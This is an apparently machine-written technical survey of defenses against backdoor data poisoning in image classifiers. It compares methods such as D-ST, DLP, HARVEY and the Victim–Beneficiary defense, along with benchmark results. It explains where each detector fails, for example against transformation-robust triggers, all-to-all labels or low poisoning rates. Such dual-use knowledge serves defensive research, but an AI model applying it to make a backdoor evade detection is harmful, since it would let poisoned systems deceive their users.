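D-ST also splits the dataset only once, so errors in the split can't grow from one epoch to the next, but D-ST can't correct them either. A poisoned sample placed in the clean group keeps its label throughout training.

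Chen and colleagues also propose Distinguishment and Backdoor Removal (D-BR), which starts from a normally trained network that contains a backdoor. It alternates between one epoch of unlearning the poisoned group and one epoch of training on the clean group. On CIFAR-10, D-BR lowered the average attack success rate over seven attacks from 97.29% to 0.31%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

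### How accurate the groups are

For most dirty-label attacks, Chen and colleagues report that nearly 100% of the images in each group, clean and poisoned, belonged there. They mention finding about five poisoned samples among the 10,000 labels in the clean group, a similar share to the eight in 25,000 that remained after DBD's filtering in its own BadNets test.

The figures for clean-label attacks are less informative. In the test of SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class, only 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. More than 99% of the clean group was clean, but a random selection would have been about 99% clean too. The poisoned group held 2,500 images, so it could be at most 20% poisoned even if it included all 500.

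The type of network matters too. Under BadNets, the poisoned group was 100% poisoned with ResNet-18 and VGG-19 but only 21.09% with DenseNet-161 and 9.00% with ResNet-50. Since 4,500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, or 9%, ResNet-50 did no better at choosing this group than picking images at random. Chen and colleagues suggest that squared distance works poorly when there are many features, and ResNet-50 computes 2,048 while ResNet-18 computes 512. The clean group was still at least 99.9% clean with both DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50, and D-ST kept attack success with ResNet-50 to 5.89%, so the clean group seems to matter more to the defense than the poisoned one.

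### What the ablations show

Chen and colleagues trained D-ST's features in three different ways, then trained the final layer as usual. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in percent.

| Labels used to train the features | BadNets | Blended | SIG | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.63 / 1.52 | 83.49 / 0 | 83.10 / 0 | 83.77 / 4.88 |
| Clean group only (D-ST) | 92.77 / 0.03 | 91.82 / 0 | 90.07 / 0 | 90.46 / 6.40 |
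| All, including poisoned ones | 92.98 / 0 | 94.18 / 0 | 94.51 / 99.77 | 94.67 / 98.34 |

Using a fifth of the labels raises clean accuracy by about seven to eight points. Using the rest adds at most another 4.4 points and lets both clean-label attacks succeed.

Oddly, the dirty-label attacks fail even when the features come from all the labels. Chen and colleagues credit the unlearning term in the second stage. This term is probably weaker against clean-label attacks because most images in the poisoned group are clean in that case, so it mainly trains the network away from correct answers.

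They tested the thresholds using D-BR. As the clean group grew, clean accuracy rose and then leveled off. At 80% of the dataset, the clean group could include enough poison to raise attack success. They recommend a clean group of 20% to 40%. Without a poisoned group, attack success could be very high, but making that group too large reduced clean accuracy.

The fixed 5% poisoned group works less well when the poisoning rate is low. When the attacker poisoned 5% of the non-target images instead of 10%, BadNets' success rate against D-ST rose from 0.03% to 9.44%. Only 2,250 images were poisoned at the lower rate, so at least 250 of the 2,500 in the poisoned group were clean. Chen and colleagues blame this contamination, but it explains the simultaneous drop in clean accuracy, from 92.77% to 89.38%, better than it explains the rise in attack success.

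FCT also did better than other ways of choosing the groups for D-BR. With FCT, attack success was below 0.5% for all four attacks tested. ABL's loss ranking worked against all of them except Blended, where attack success was 24.72%. DBD's loss ranking failed against three of the four. The comparison is unfair to DBD if Chen and colleagues applied its rule to their backdoored network, because that rule assumes a network without the backdoor.

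### An independent test of the split

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) tested D-ST's split while evaluating its own defense. The tests included WaNet and the input-aware attack, which Chen, Wu and Wang had left out because the original versions require control over training. The table shows some of the results at a 10% poisoning rate. WRN-16-1 is a small network, and Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 small images in 200 classes.

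| Network and dataset | Attack | Poisoned samples kept out of the clean group | Poisoned share of the clean group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 99.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Blended | 98.59% | 0.44% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 89.24% | 1.34% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 23.62% | 8.31% |
| WRN-16-1, CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 7.28% | 9.96% |
| WRN-16-1, CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 96.34% | 0.67% |
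| ResNet-34, Tiny-ImageNet | Blended | 3.42% | 10.17% |
| ResNet-34, Tiny-ImageNet | WaNet | 91.81% | 0.92% |

The split works well in some cases and is useless in others, depending on both the attack and the dataset. Blended is easy to detect on CIFAR-10 and nearly impossible to detect on Tiny-ImageNet, while the reverse is true of WaNet.

These tests probably make D-ST look worse than it is. Zhao and Wressnegger say they used the published settings, which would put 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in the clean group, but their figures for WaNet with ResNet-18 imply about 46,000. A smaller group from the same ranking might have contained much less poison. They also describe D-ST as learning only from its clean group, whereas the original uses all three groups.

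On the small network, the split barely separated BadNets images from clean ones. Of the roughly 3,500 images it set aside, 10.5% were poisoned, compared with 10% of the whole dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger think the network was too small to learn the ordinary classification task fully during the split. If so, its features for clean images would be unstable, and rotation could change them as much as it changes the features of poisoned images.

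### When the signal weakens

A trigger that survives the transformations removes the signal and can reverse it, as in the last row of the invented example. Something similar may have happened with Blended on Tiny-ImageNet, where only 6.8% of the images set aside were poisoned, a smaller share than in a random selection. Attackers can also design triggers to survive transformations. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* found that fixed triggers are vulnerable to transformations but proposed a way to make attacks withstand them.

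Other defenses instead treat stable images as suspicious. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) found that the network's response to most BadNets and Blended samples stayed consistent under adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to mislead a network. This is compatible with Chen, Wu and Wang's result, because a rotation disrupts the trigger and so changes poisoned images more than clean ones, whereas a disturbance that leaves the trigger working affects them less. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure whether a given transformation will disrupt it.

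Clean images can be sensitive to transformations too. An upside-down photograph of a frog is still recognizable, but rotating a traffic sign with an arrow can change its meaning, so many clean signs might have high FCT. In their published tests, FCT's inventors used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, all of which contain photographs of ordinary objects. Even on these datasets, images that look similar from any angle are more likely to enter the clean group, and no quota ensures that every class is well represented.

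The attacker's choice of labels may also matter. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied a related signal, the drop in the network's confidence when they amplified an image's pixel values or altered the network's weights. This signal separated poisoned from clean images when BadNets used one target label, but it failed in all-to-all attacks, which give each poisoned image the label of the next class, and in untargeted attacks, which use random labels. The network also learned these backdoors more slowly, which could be a problem for a method that trains its detector for only two epochs. However, Hou and colleagues did not test FCT, and D-ST held an all-to-all version of BadNets to 2.05% in its own paper.

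Related signals may also fail outside image classification. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports that existing methods for detecting poisoned samples were ineffective on segmentation networks, which assign a class to each pixel instead of the whole image. The methods tested included STRIP, which checks whether predictions stay consistent when the input is perturbed, and TeCo, which does the same with image corruptions such as noise.

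## Learning the backdoor first in order to find the poisoned samples

D-ST trains a backdoored network to measure how its features change when an image is rotated. Three other defenses also train a backdoored network but use only its predictions. A network usually learns a trigger faster than it learns to recognize cats and trucks, so the images it classifies most confidently early in training tend to be the poisoned ones.

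*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses one network, the Victim, to learn the backdoor and select training images for a second, the Beneficiary. *DLP* (Ying and Wu, 2024) uses a single network that learns the backdoor, unlearns it and then continues training with very few labels. HARVEY (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) trains a network to recognize almost nothing except the backdoor. None of the three needs clean images, whereas ASD needs 100 as seeds.

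### Confidence as the signal

All three papers run their main experiments at a 10% poisoning rate. Suppose the attacker adds the square to 500 CIFAR-10 images from each class and labels all 5,000 of them "cat". The dataset then has 9,500 images labeled "cat", of which 4,500 are ordinary cats.

After a little training, the network assigns nearly all its probability to "cat" when it sees the square, but spreads its probability over several classes for most other images. Zhu and colleagues and Ying and Wu both measure this spread with the entropy of the prediction:

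$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if every class has the same amount. Zhu and colleagues rescale it so that the lowest value in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. On CIFAR-10, they treat an image as suspicious if its rescaled entropy is below 0.2.

The predictions in the table below are invented, with the leftover probability spread evenly over the other nine classes. Entropies in the dataset are assumed to cover the whole possible range.

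| Image | Top prediction | Rescaled entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with the square, labeled "cat" | 99% "cat" | 0.03 | Suspicious |
| Ship on open water | 95% "ship" | 0.13 | Suspicious |
| Cat in an odd pose | 50% "cat" | 0.78 | Trusted |

The defense discards the ship image's label because the image is easy to recognize. DBD tends to make the opposite mistake, rejecting clean images that are hard to recognize. A defense that learns the backdoor first keeps those images without needing anything like ASD's meta-split.

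Ying and Wu compared entropy with training loss, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, and found that entropy picked out samples most accurately under every attack they tried. They suggest it beats the loss because it uses the probabilities of all classes.

### Keeping the detector from learning the ordinary task

With enough training, a network also becomes confident about most clean images, so confidence can no longer be used to identify the poisoned ones. The three defenses delay this in different ways.

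DLP stops after 10 epochs. In the BadNets test, the attack success rate was already 99.96% by then, but clean accuracy had also reached 75.54%. The network had learned much of the ordinary task, so many clean images probably had low entropy. DLP can still work because it uses only the two ends of the entropy ranking.

Zhu and colleagues train the Victim on the whole dataset for one epoch and then only on the images that are currently suspicious, so it trains more on the trigger and less on everything else. Some poisoned images still have high entropy after the first epoch, so the threshold starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 over three epochs. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, it falls to 0.4 over six epochs.

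The Victim still learns from the easy clean images in the suspicious set, so the entropy of clean images keeps falling and the trusted set shrinks. Zhu and colleagues therefore update the Victim only once every five epochs while the Beneficiary trains on the trusted images.

HARVEY goes further and makes its detector unlearn the clean images:

1. Train a network normally for 20 epochs, take the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as the first suspicious set, and discard the network.
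2. Train a new network, the reference network, on the suspicious set for ten epochs. As in ABL, training reverses direction for any sample whose loss drops below a floor, here 0.01.
3. Train the reference network for one epoch to *raise* its loss on the other images, counting only those it classifies correctly.
4. Score the whole dataset with the reference network and flag the images whose labels it predicts well.
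5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds, each time training on the half of the flagged images with the lowest loss, plus a few images from any class that is nearly absent.

If the first suspicious set contains nearly all 5,000 poisoned images, 20% of it is poisoned, twice the share in the full dataset. The share grows in later rounds as the reference network gets better at finding the trigger.

The unlearning in step 3 minimizes

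$$-0.01 \sum_{x \,:\, f(x) = y} \ell_{\text{CE}}(x, y)$$

over the images that the previous round did not flag. When Zhao and Wressnegger left this step out, the final clean accuracy fell from 93.34% to 86.69% under BadNets and from 93.56% to 80.89% under WaNet. The weight has to stay small, since values of 0.015 or more either lowered clean accuracy or spoiled the split. Raising the floor in step 2 to 0.02 also caused trouble, because the reference network then learned the triggers of WaNet and the input-aware attack less well.

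*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes confusion training, a detector based on the same idea, which unlearns clean data while learning the poisoned dataset. It needs clean images, but HARVEY doesn't because it uses its own split of the data. According to the paper, poisoned samples become harder to distinguish when the defender can't train the whole network, for example when most of it comes from someone else and has to stay fixed.

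### Getting the ordinary cats back

Unlearning doesn't solve the problem for the target class. After 20 rounds, HARVEY's reference network is so biased toward "cat" that it also predicts "cat" for ordinary cats. Most of the 4,500 clean cats are therefore flagged, and a classifier trained without them would recognize cats poorly.

HARVEY rescores the flagged images with the reference network from the first round, when the bias was weaker. Images with high loss under this older network go back to the trusted set. Zhao and Wressnegger call this step meta-splitting, but it differs from ASD's meta-split, which measures how far the loss falls during an extra epoch of training. Using the network from the ninth round instead lowered clean accuracy, because clean images from the target class had low loss by then.

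The Victim could develop the same bias, since it trains on a set full of images labeled "cat". Zhu and colleagues have no separate step for recovering ordinary cat images, but their clean accuracy of about 94% suggests they lost few.

### Where to draw the line

DBD discards half of the labels regardless of how much of the dataset is poisoned. DLP also uses a fixed share, but a much smaller one. It treats the 1% of images with the lowest entropy as poisoned and trusts the labels of an equal number with the highest entropy, drawn from every class. The default must be 500 trusted images in total, or 50 per class, rather than 500 per class, because Ying and Wu write that a setting of 0.1% uses only 50 images.

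A group this small can be almost entirely poisoned even if the ranking is mediocre, because DLP needs to find only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. This advantage disappears when poison is rare. If the attacker poisons only 250 images, at least half of the 500 that DLP treats as poisoned are clean. Ying and Wu tested poisoning rates from 10% to 50%.

Zhu and colleagues set their threshold by fitting two bell curves to the entropies, one for poisoned images and one for clean images. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and standard deviation of the lower curve and $\mu_2$ the mean of the higher one. They trained the Victim until

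$$\mu_1 + 3\sigma_1 < \mu_2$$

and then looked at $\mu_1 + \sigma_1$. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with BadNets and Blended, this was about 0.2 after two to three epochs, so they used 0.2 for all the other attacks as well. They also tried an automatic version that fits the curves anew for each dataset and sets the threshold at $\mu_1 + 0.5\sigma_1$. It kept attack success at or below 2.51% on CIFAR-10, although clean accuracy under WaNet fell from 94.15% to 91.74%. The curves are useful only early on, because they move closer together as the Victim keeps training.

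HARVEY uses only the reverse half of SCE, which equals $C(1 - p_y)$ for a positive constant $C$, and flags an image if this loss is below $C/2$. The constant cancels out, so HARVEY flags an image exactly when $p_y$, the probability of the given label, is above 0.5. This cutoff is the same for any $C$, which helps because the paper's stated threshold of 4.6052 corresponds to a different constant from the one given beside it.

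Zhao and Wressnegger argue that this loss separates the samples better than cross-entropy or the full SCE. But for a given network, all three rank the images in the same order, so much of the difference probably comes from the threshold. The table converts each threshold into a probability, assuming that $C$ is 9.21 and that the 5.0 they mention applies to both cross-entropy and the full SCE. The other cells give clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

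| Loss and threshold | Flags an image if its label's probability exceeds | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse cross-entropy, $C/2$ | 50% | 93.34 / 0.56 | 93.37 / 0.58 | 93.56 / 1.22 |
| SCE, 5.0 | about 47% | 90.90 / 0.16 | 93.01 / 0.61 | 89.82 / 0.26 |
| Cross-entropy, 5.0 | 0.7% | 89.85 / 0.23 | 87.82 / 3.01 | 84.07 / 0.08 |

A cutoff of 0.7% would flag many clean images, which would explain why cross-entropy gave the lowest clean accuracy. The main advantage of the reverse loss is its fixed range, which lets a defender choose the midpoint as the cutoff without knowing which samples are poisoned.

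HARVEY uses a threshold on the loss instead of removing a fixed share of the images, so the number it removes depends on the dataset. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Zhao and Wressnegger report.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Images removed | Clean images among them | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 5,000 | 8,978 | 3,978 | 0 |
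| CIFAR-10, Blended | 5,000 | 7,164 | 2,164 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 5,000 | 7,313 | 2,386 | 73 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 2,500 | 4,114 | 1,616 | 2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | 10,000 | 10,047 | 48 | 1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, label-consistent | 500 | 730 | 235 | 5 |

DBD would discard 25,000 labels in each CIFAR-10 case and 50,000 in each Tiny-ImageNet case. HARVEY removes fewer images, but many of those it removes on CIFAR-10 are clean. In the BadNets case, these clean images probably didn't come mostly from the target class, since clean accuracy fell by only half a point.

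The three defenses would therefore divide the example dataset very differently:

| Defense | Images that keep their labels | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Victim and Beneficiary | All with rescaled entropy of at least 0.2; the number changes as the Victim trains | They stay in training without labels |
| DLP | 500, or 50 per class | 500 serve for unlearning; then all 49,500 stay in training without labels |
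| HARVEY | About 41,000 | About 9,000 leave the dataset |

### AttentionMix

The Victim misses many poisoned images when the trigger is subtle. A network trained only on the images it did not flag had an attack success rate of 90.97% under WaNet and 93.04% under the input-aware attack. The Beneficiary therefore trains on blended images. Unlike MixUp, which blends two whole images, AttentionMix blends only the region of the first image to which the network responds most strongly.

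To find this region, AttentionMix adds up the squares of the network's last feature maps, enlarges the result to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. This gives an attention map $A_1$ for the first image and $A_2$ for the second. The mask $M$ is 1 wherever $A_1$ is at least 0.1 and 0 elsewhere. The method then computes the share of each image's attention that lies inside the mask:

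$$w_1 = \frac{\sum M A_1}{\sum A_1}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\sum M A_2}{\sum A_2}$$

Outside the mask, the first image stays as it is. Inside, the two images mix in proportion to these shares:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M)\,x_1 + M\,\frac{w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2}{w_1 + w_2}$$

$$\tilde{y} = (1 - w_1)\,y_1 + w_1\,\frac{w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2}{w_1 + w_2}$$

Suppose the trusted set mistakenly includes a photograph of a truck with the square, labeled "cat". The area around the square holds 90% of the truck photograph's attention, and the same area of a ship photograph holds 30%. The square then keeps 75% of its strength, and the new label is 78% "cat" and 22% "ship". If that area of the ship photograph is only sky and holds 10% of the attention, the square keeps 90% of its strength and the label is still 91% "cat".

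Zhu and colleagues chose these weights to keep irrelevant background out of the blend, but they can leave a small corner trigger nearly intact. The method also relies on the attention maps coming from a network that has learned the trigger, because a clean network would respond mainly to the truck.

The results are consistent with this. The table gives the attack success rate against the full defense with different ways of blending. CutMix pastes a random patch of one image onto another, and Attentive CutMix pastes the region with the most attention.

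| Blending method | BadNets | Blended | Input-aware | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 0.27 | 3.49 | 42.10 | 20.03 |
| CutMix | 0.40 | 1.07 | 53.23 | 1.16 |
| Attentive CutMix | 0.40 | 4.62 | 13.38 | 2.97 |
| AttentionMix | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.13 | 1.01 |

AttentionMix has no advantage against the corner square but a large one against the input-aware attack. The paper also reports results for WaNet, but the WaNet figures for MixUp and CutMix are identical to those for the input-aware attack, which is probably a copying error.

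The mask threshold of 0.1 matters on small images. At 0.2 or 0.3, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to drop because the mask covered only a few scattered pixels that changed the label without showing anything recognizable. The threshold made little difference on the larger ImageNet photographs.

### Using the Victim to correct guessed labels

The Beneficiary trains on blended trusted images for 100 epochs. For another 100, it also trains on the suspicious images without their labels. It averages its predictions for several altered copies of each image and takes the most likely class as the guessed label $\hat{y}$. If the Beneficiary has picked up some of the backdoor, it will guess "cat" for some triggered images, as in DBD and ASD. Zhu and colleagues counter this by subtracting the Victim's prediction $p_V(x)$ from the guessed label:

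$$y' = \text{clip}\left(\hat{y} - p_V(x),\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

The clip operation replaces negative numbers with zero. Since $\hat{y}$ is 1 for the guessed class and 0 for all the others, only the guessed class can remain above zero. Subtracting the Victim's prediction therefore amounts to multiplying the image's ordinary loss by a weight, which is 1 minus the Victim's probability for the guessed class. Some invented cases show the effect:

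| Image | Beneficiary's guess | Victim's probability for that class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with the square, guessed correctly | "dog" | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Dog with the square, guessed wrongly | "cat" | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Real cat with the square | "cat" | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Clean ship | "ship" | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The wrong guess for the dog barely affects training, so it can't reinforce the backdoor. The real cat, as in a clean-label attack, also gets very little weight, even though the guess for it is right.

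If the Victim learned the ordinary task, it would assign high probability to the correct class of clean images, and their weights would fall toward zero as well.

Zhu and colleagues added the parts of the defense one at a time. The first column of numbers is clean accuracy averaged over the five attacks, and the others are each attack's success rate, all in percent.

| Version | Average clean accuracy | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | Label-consistent |
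|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 93.5 | 10.01 | 76.70 | 90.97 | 93.04 | 2.70 |
| With AttentionMix | 92.5 | 0.42 | 1.42 | 25.16 | 50.01 | 2.09 |
| With unlabeled images too | 94.1 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 28.79 | 3.29 |
| With the weights on unlabeled images | 94.1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| With the weights on trusted images as well | 94.1 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.13 | 1.01 |

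Adding the unlabeled images lowered WaNet's success rate from 25.16% to 1.23% even without the weights. At 25%, the network still gives most triggered images a label other than the target, so training on its predictions weakens the backdoor. The input-aware attack started at 50.01%, and the weights made the biggest difference against it.

In the main experiments, WaNet still succeeded 75.33% of the time after the first 100 epochs, and the final stage reduced this to 0.54%. Most guesses for triggered images must have been "cat" when that stage began, so the weights were probably essential. It isn't clear why 75.33% is so much higher than the 25.16% in the table, although a different training length could explain it.

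### Good accuracy from 500 labels

DLP removes the backdoor before it uses any unlabeled images. It trains the network for 20 epochs to raise its loss on the 500 images with the lowest entropy. It then uses FixMatch to train on the 500 images with trusted labels and the other 49,500 without labels. FixMatch uses the network's confident guesses as labels. The table cells give clean accuracy and attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after each stage.

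| Attack | After 10 ordinary epochs | After unlearning | After FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 75.54 / 99.96 | 61.16 / 0.08 | 93.08 / 0.24 |
| Label-consistent | 74.36 / 99.86 | 70.99 / 0.04 | 92.04 / 0.21 |
| Blended | 71.81 / 99.99 | 45.93 / 0.02 | 91.93 / 0 |
| SIG | 69.04 / 100 | 52.04 / 0 | 92.98 / 0 |

The accuracy comes partly from the 500 labels and partly from the first ten epochs, when the network trained on all 50,000 labels. After unlearning, the network still classified 46% to 71% of test images correctly, so FixMatch started with many usable guesses about the unlabeled images. Better guesses let it use more of those images.

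Ying and Wu's final accuracy is surprisingly high for WRN-16-1, a small network. Zhao and Wressnegger trained the same type of network normally on clean CIFAR-10, with every label, and reached only 89.42%. Ying and Wu report 93.31% for ordinary training on clean data, so their setup may differ in some way that raises all their results.

With only 0.1% of the images in each group, BadNets succeeded 34.26% of the time and clean accuracy was 87.25%. This high success rate suggests that 50 images were too few to unlearn the trigger. Using 5% or 10% worked about as well as using 1%.

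Ying and Wu argue that FixMatch can't restore the backdoor, because its heavy image alterations destroy the trigger and the poisoned images have no labels. Their ablation suggests that the unlearning stage matters more. When they skipped unlearning and went straight to FixMatch, attack success hardly fell, so FixMatch preserves a backdoor already in the network. Connor and Emanuele also showed that FixMatch can create one from unlabeled images alone.

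### HARVEY's final step uses no unlabeled data

HARVEY deletes the flagged images and trains a new network on the rest with ordinary supervised learning for 100 epochs. Its default version therefore doesn't belong to the family of defenses that discard labels but keep the images. Zhao and Wressnegger did test a version that does, using MixMatch with the flagged images as unlabeled data:

| Attack | Supervised training only | MixMatch |
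|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.34 / 0.56 | 92.36 / 0.07 |
| Blended | 93.37 / 0.58 | 94.12 / 0.22 |
| Input-aware | 93.11 / 0.77 | 92.87 / 0.16 |
| WaNet | 93.56 / 1.22 | 92.44 / 0.48 |

MixMatch lowered attack success in all four cases but improved clean accuracy only under the Blended attack. It also took six times as long, and Zhao and Wressnegger decided the benefit was too small. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training takes 0.52 hours and their default defense takes 0.95. Slightly more than half of that 0.95 hours is spent finding the poisoned images.

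Deleting suspicious images works for HARVEY because HARVEY misses very few poisoned images and keeps about 41,000 labeled ones. DBD discards 25,000 labels, so it needs the unlabeled images much more.

### Backdoors that a network doesn't learn first

These detectors all fail if the network doesn't learn the backdoor before the ordinary task. Ying and Wu say DLP can hardly defend against attacks with several target labels because the poisoned samples no longer stand out during early training. This fits what Hou and colleagues found for all-to-all attacks.

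A low poisoning rate could cause the same problem, since the network has fewer examples from which to learn the trigger. Zhu and colleagues tested rates from 10% to 50% and found that the Victim learned the trigger better as the rate rose, but attack success sometimes rose too, for example at 20% for SIG and 40% for WaNet. They suggest that the Victim identified a larger share of the poisoned images but still missed more of them in total. Zhao and Wressnegger tested lower rates and report that HARVEY still worked.

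If a dataset contains no poison, the detector has no backdoor to learn, so any images it flags are clean. Using these defenses on such a dataset seems to lower accuracy only slightly. On clean CIFAR-10, HARVEY reached 93.79% accuracy with a ResNet-18, compared with 93.87% for ordinary training, and DLP reached 93.01%, compared with 93.31% for ordinary training in its own setup.

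## Reported results and why they disagree

Most of the scores given so far come from the inventors of each defense. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares backdoor attacks and defenses under one set of rules. It isn't fully independent of the defenses described here, because its first author, Baoyuan Wu, helped invent DBD and D-ST.

### BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks against nine defenses and against no defense. They used five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, five networks and four datasets, for 8,000 combinations in total. DBD is the only one of the nine defenses that discards suspicious labels and trains semi-supervised. An extended edition, *BackdoorBench* (2024), has 20 attacks and 32 defenses and reports 11,492 attack-defense pairs. Testing every attack and defense with its four networks, four datasets and five poisoning rates would give 51,200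 combinations, so it covers about a fifth of them.

Wu and colleagues take each defense's settings from its original paper where they can and keep them fixed for every attack, dataset and network, which favors defenses that work without adjustment. They argue that results from an extensive search over settings would have little practical use, because a defender has no rule for choosing the best values.

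They also add a third measure, robust accuracy, the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to their true class. If an attack fails but the network still mislabels a triggered truck as "ship", only robust accuracy reflects the error. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, most defenses that stopped an attack also restored the true class. They did so less often on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. The DBD and ASD papers don't report robust accuracy.

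Wu and colleagues leave DBD out of the main paper's charts and cover it in the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*. At a 5% poisoning rate, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures gave fairly similar results on all four datasets, but the other defenses, including DBD, could do much better or worse against a given attack when the dataset changed. DBD's semi-supervised stage was also unstable on their version of the VGG-19 network, which lacks batch normalization (rescaling a layer's outputs during training), but DBD was stable when VGG-19 included it.

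### Is heavy poisoning easier to stop?

One of BackdoorBench's main findings is that some defenses work better when more of the data is poisoned. Wu and colleagues explain that heavy poisoning makes the difference between poisoned and clean samples more obvious. Their clearest example is ABL against the label-consistent attack. At a 5% poisoning rate, none of the 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned, and at 10% all of them were.

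This example is less general than it seems. A clean-label attack can poison only images of the target class, which is "airplane" in BackdoorBench. That class has 5,000 training images, exactly 10% of CIFAR-10, so if the attack really reached 10%, it poisoned every airplane image. ABL then needed only to pick any 500 images labeled "airplane".

The same problem probably affects the explanation for fine-tuning, which retrains a backdoored network on a few clean images. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 99% of those images correctly at 5% poisoning but only 92% at 10%. Wu and colleagues say that too much poison makes the network fit clean data less well, but a network that has never seen an airplane without the trigger would misclassify many ordinary airplanes, which make up about a tenth of the images. The third example is a pruning defense tested against SIG, another clean-label attack.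 The finding may still hold for dirty-label attacks, but these examples don't show it.

Gao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about ABL's performance against the label-consistent attack. ABL reduced the attack success rate to 1.3%, even though they poisoned only a quarter of the target class. However, they tuned ABL for each attack and made the cat images harder to recognize, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels instead of 8.

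The table shows how the main settings differ on CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Huang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | PreAct-ResNet18 |
| Target class | Cats | Cats | Airplanes |
| BadNets trigger | 2×2 square | 2×2 square | 3×3 square |
| Strength of Blended pattern | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Label-consistent changes, in brightness levels | 16 or 32 | 16 | 8 |
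| SimCLR epochs for DBD | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| MixMatch batch size for DBD | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Settings of rival defenses | NAD and DPSGD tuned for each attack | Fine-Pruning, NAD and ABL tuned for each attack | Fixed |

DPSGD, in the last row, limits how much any single sample can influence training and adds random noise.

### Scores on CIFAR-10

The next table gives results for the main defenses, in percent. Clean accuracy is averaged over the attacks listed in each row, and the other figures are attack success rates. The poisoning rate applies to the dirty-label attacks. The last column shows the label-consistent attack for contrast.

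| Defense | Measured by | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gao and colleagues | 5% | 94.2 | 100 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| ABL | Gao and colleagues | 5% | 90.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| DBD | Huang and colleagues | 5% | 91.4 | 0.96 | 1.73 | 0.39 | – | 0.01 |
| DBD | Gao and colleagues | 5% | 91.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 |
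| ASD | Gao and colleagues | 5% | 93.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| D-ST | Chen, Wu and Wang | 9% | 91.7 | 0.03 | 0 | – | – | 6.40 |
| Victim and Beneficiary | Zhu and colleagues | 10% | 94.1 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| DLP | Ying and Wu | 10% | 92.4 | 0.24 | 0 | – | – | 0.21 |
| HARVEY | Zhao and Wressnegger | 10% | 93.3 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 0.77 | – |

On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues' results for DBD closely match those in the original paper. For each of the four attacks that both papers tested, clean accuracy differs by less than one percentage point and attack success by at most about one point. But the two papers disagree completely on another dataset.

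Only the four rows from Gao and colleagues come from the same set of experiments, so readers can't use the table to rank all the defenses. The Victim and Beneficiary defense, for example, has the highest clean accuracy but was tested at twice the poisoning rate used for ASD. DLP used WRN-16-1, a much smaller network than the ResNet-18 used for the DBD, ASD and HARVEY scores.

Small differences in attack success rate mean very little. A model with 93% accuracy could have an attack success rate of about 0.8% from ordinary errors alone, so a defense at 0.5% isn't clearly safer than one at 1.5%.

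Chance also affects the reported results. Averaged over five sets of seed images, ASD did slightly worse than in Gao and colleagues' main table. Across BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, its clean accuracy was 92.9% instead of 93.3%, and attack success was 1.9% instead of 1.35%. Using these averages cuts ASD's lead over DBD in clean accuracy on the same attacks from 1.8 points to 1.4.

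Some attack success rates look too low. Huang and colleagues report 0.01% for DBD against the label-consistent attack with changes of up to 16 levels, or about one image in 9,000. Clean accuracy was 89.67%, so ordinary errors should have put about 1% of the triggered images in the target class, cat. The network may have learned to avoid predicting cat. DBD could cause this by discarding the labels of most cat images, which would also help explain why clean accuracy fell by 5.2 points. Accuracy on ordinary cat images would show whether it did, but they don't report it.

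DBD has a similar problem with the sample-specific attack. Gao and colleagues measured a 0.5% attack success rate but only 83.2% clean accuracy, eleven points lower than without a defense. They don't explain why the accuracy fell so much. ASD had 92.4% clean accuracy and a 2.1% attack success rate.

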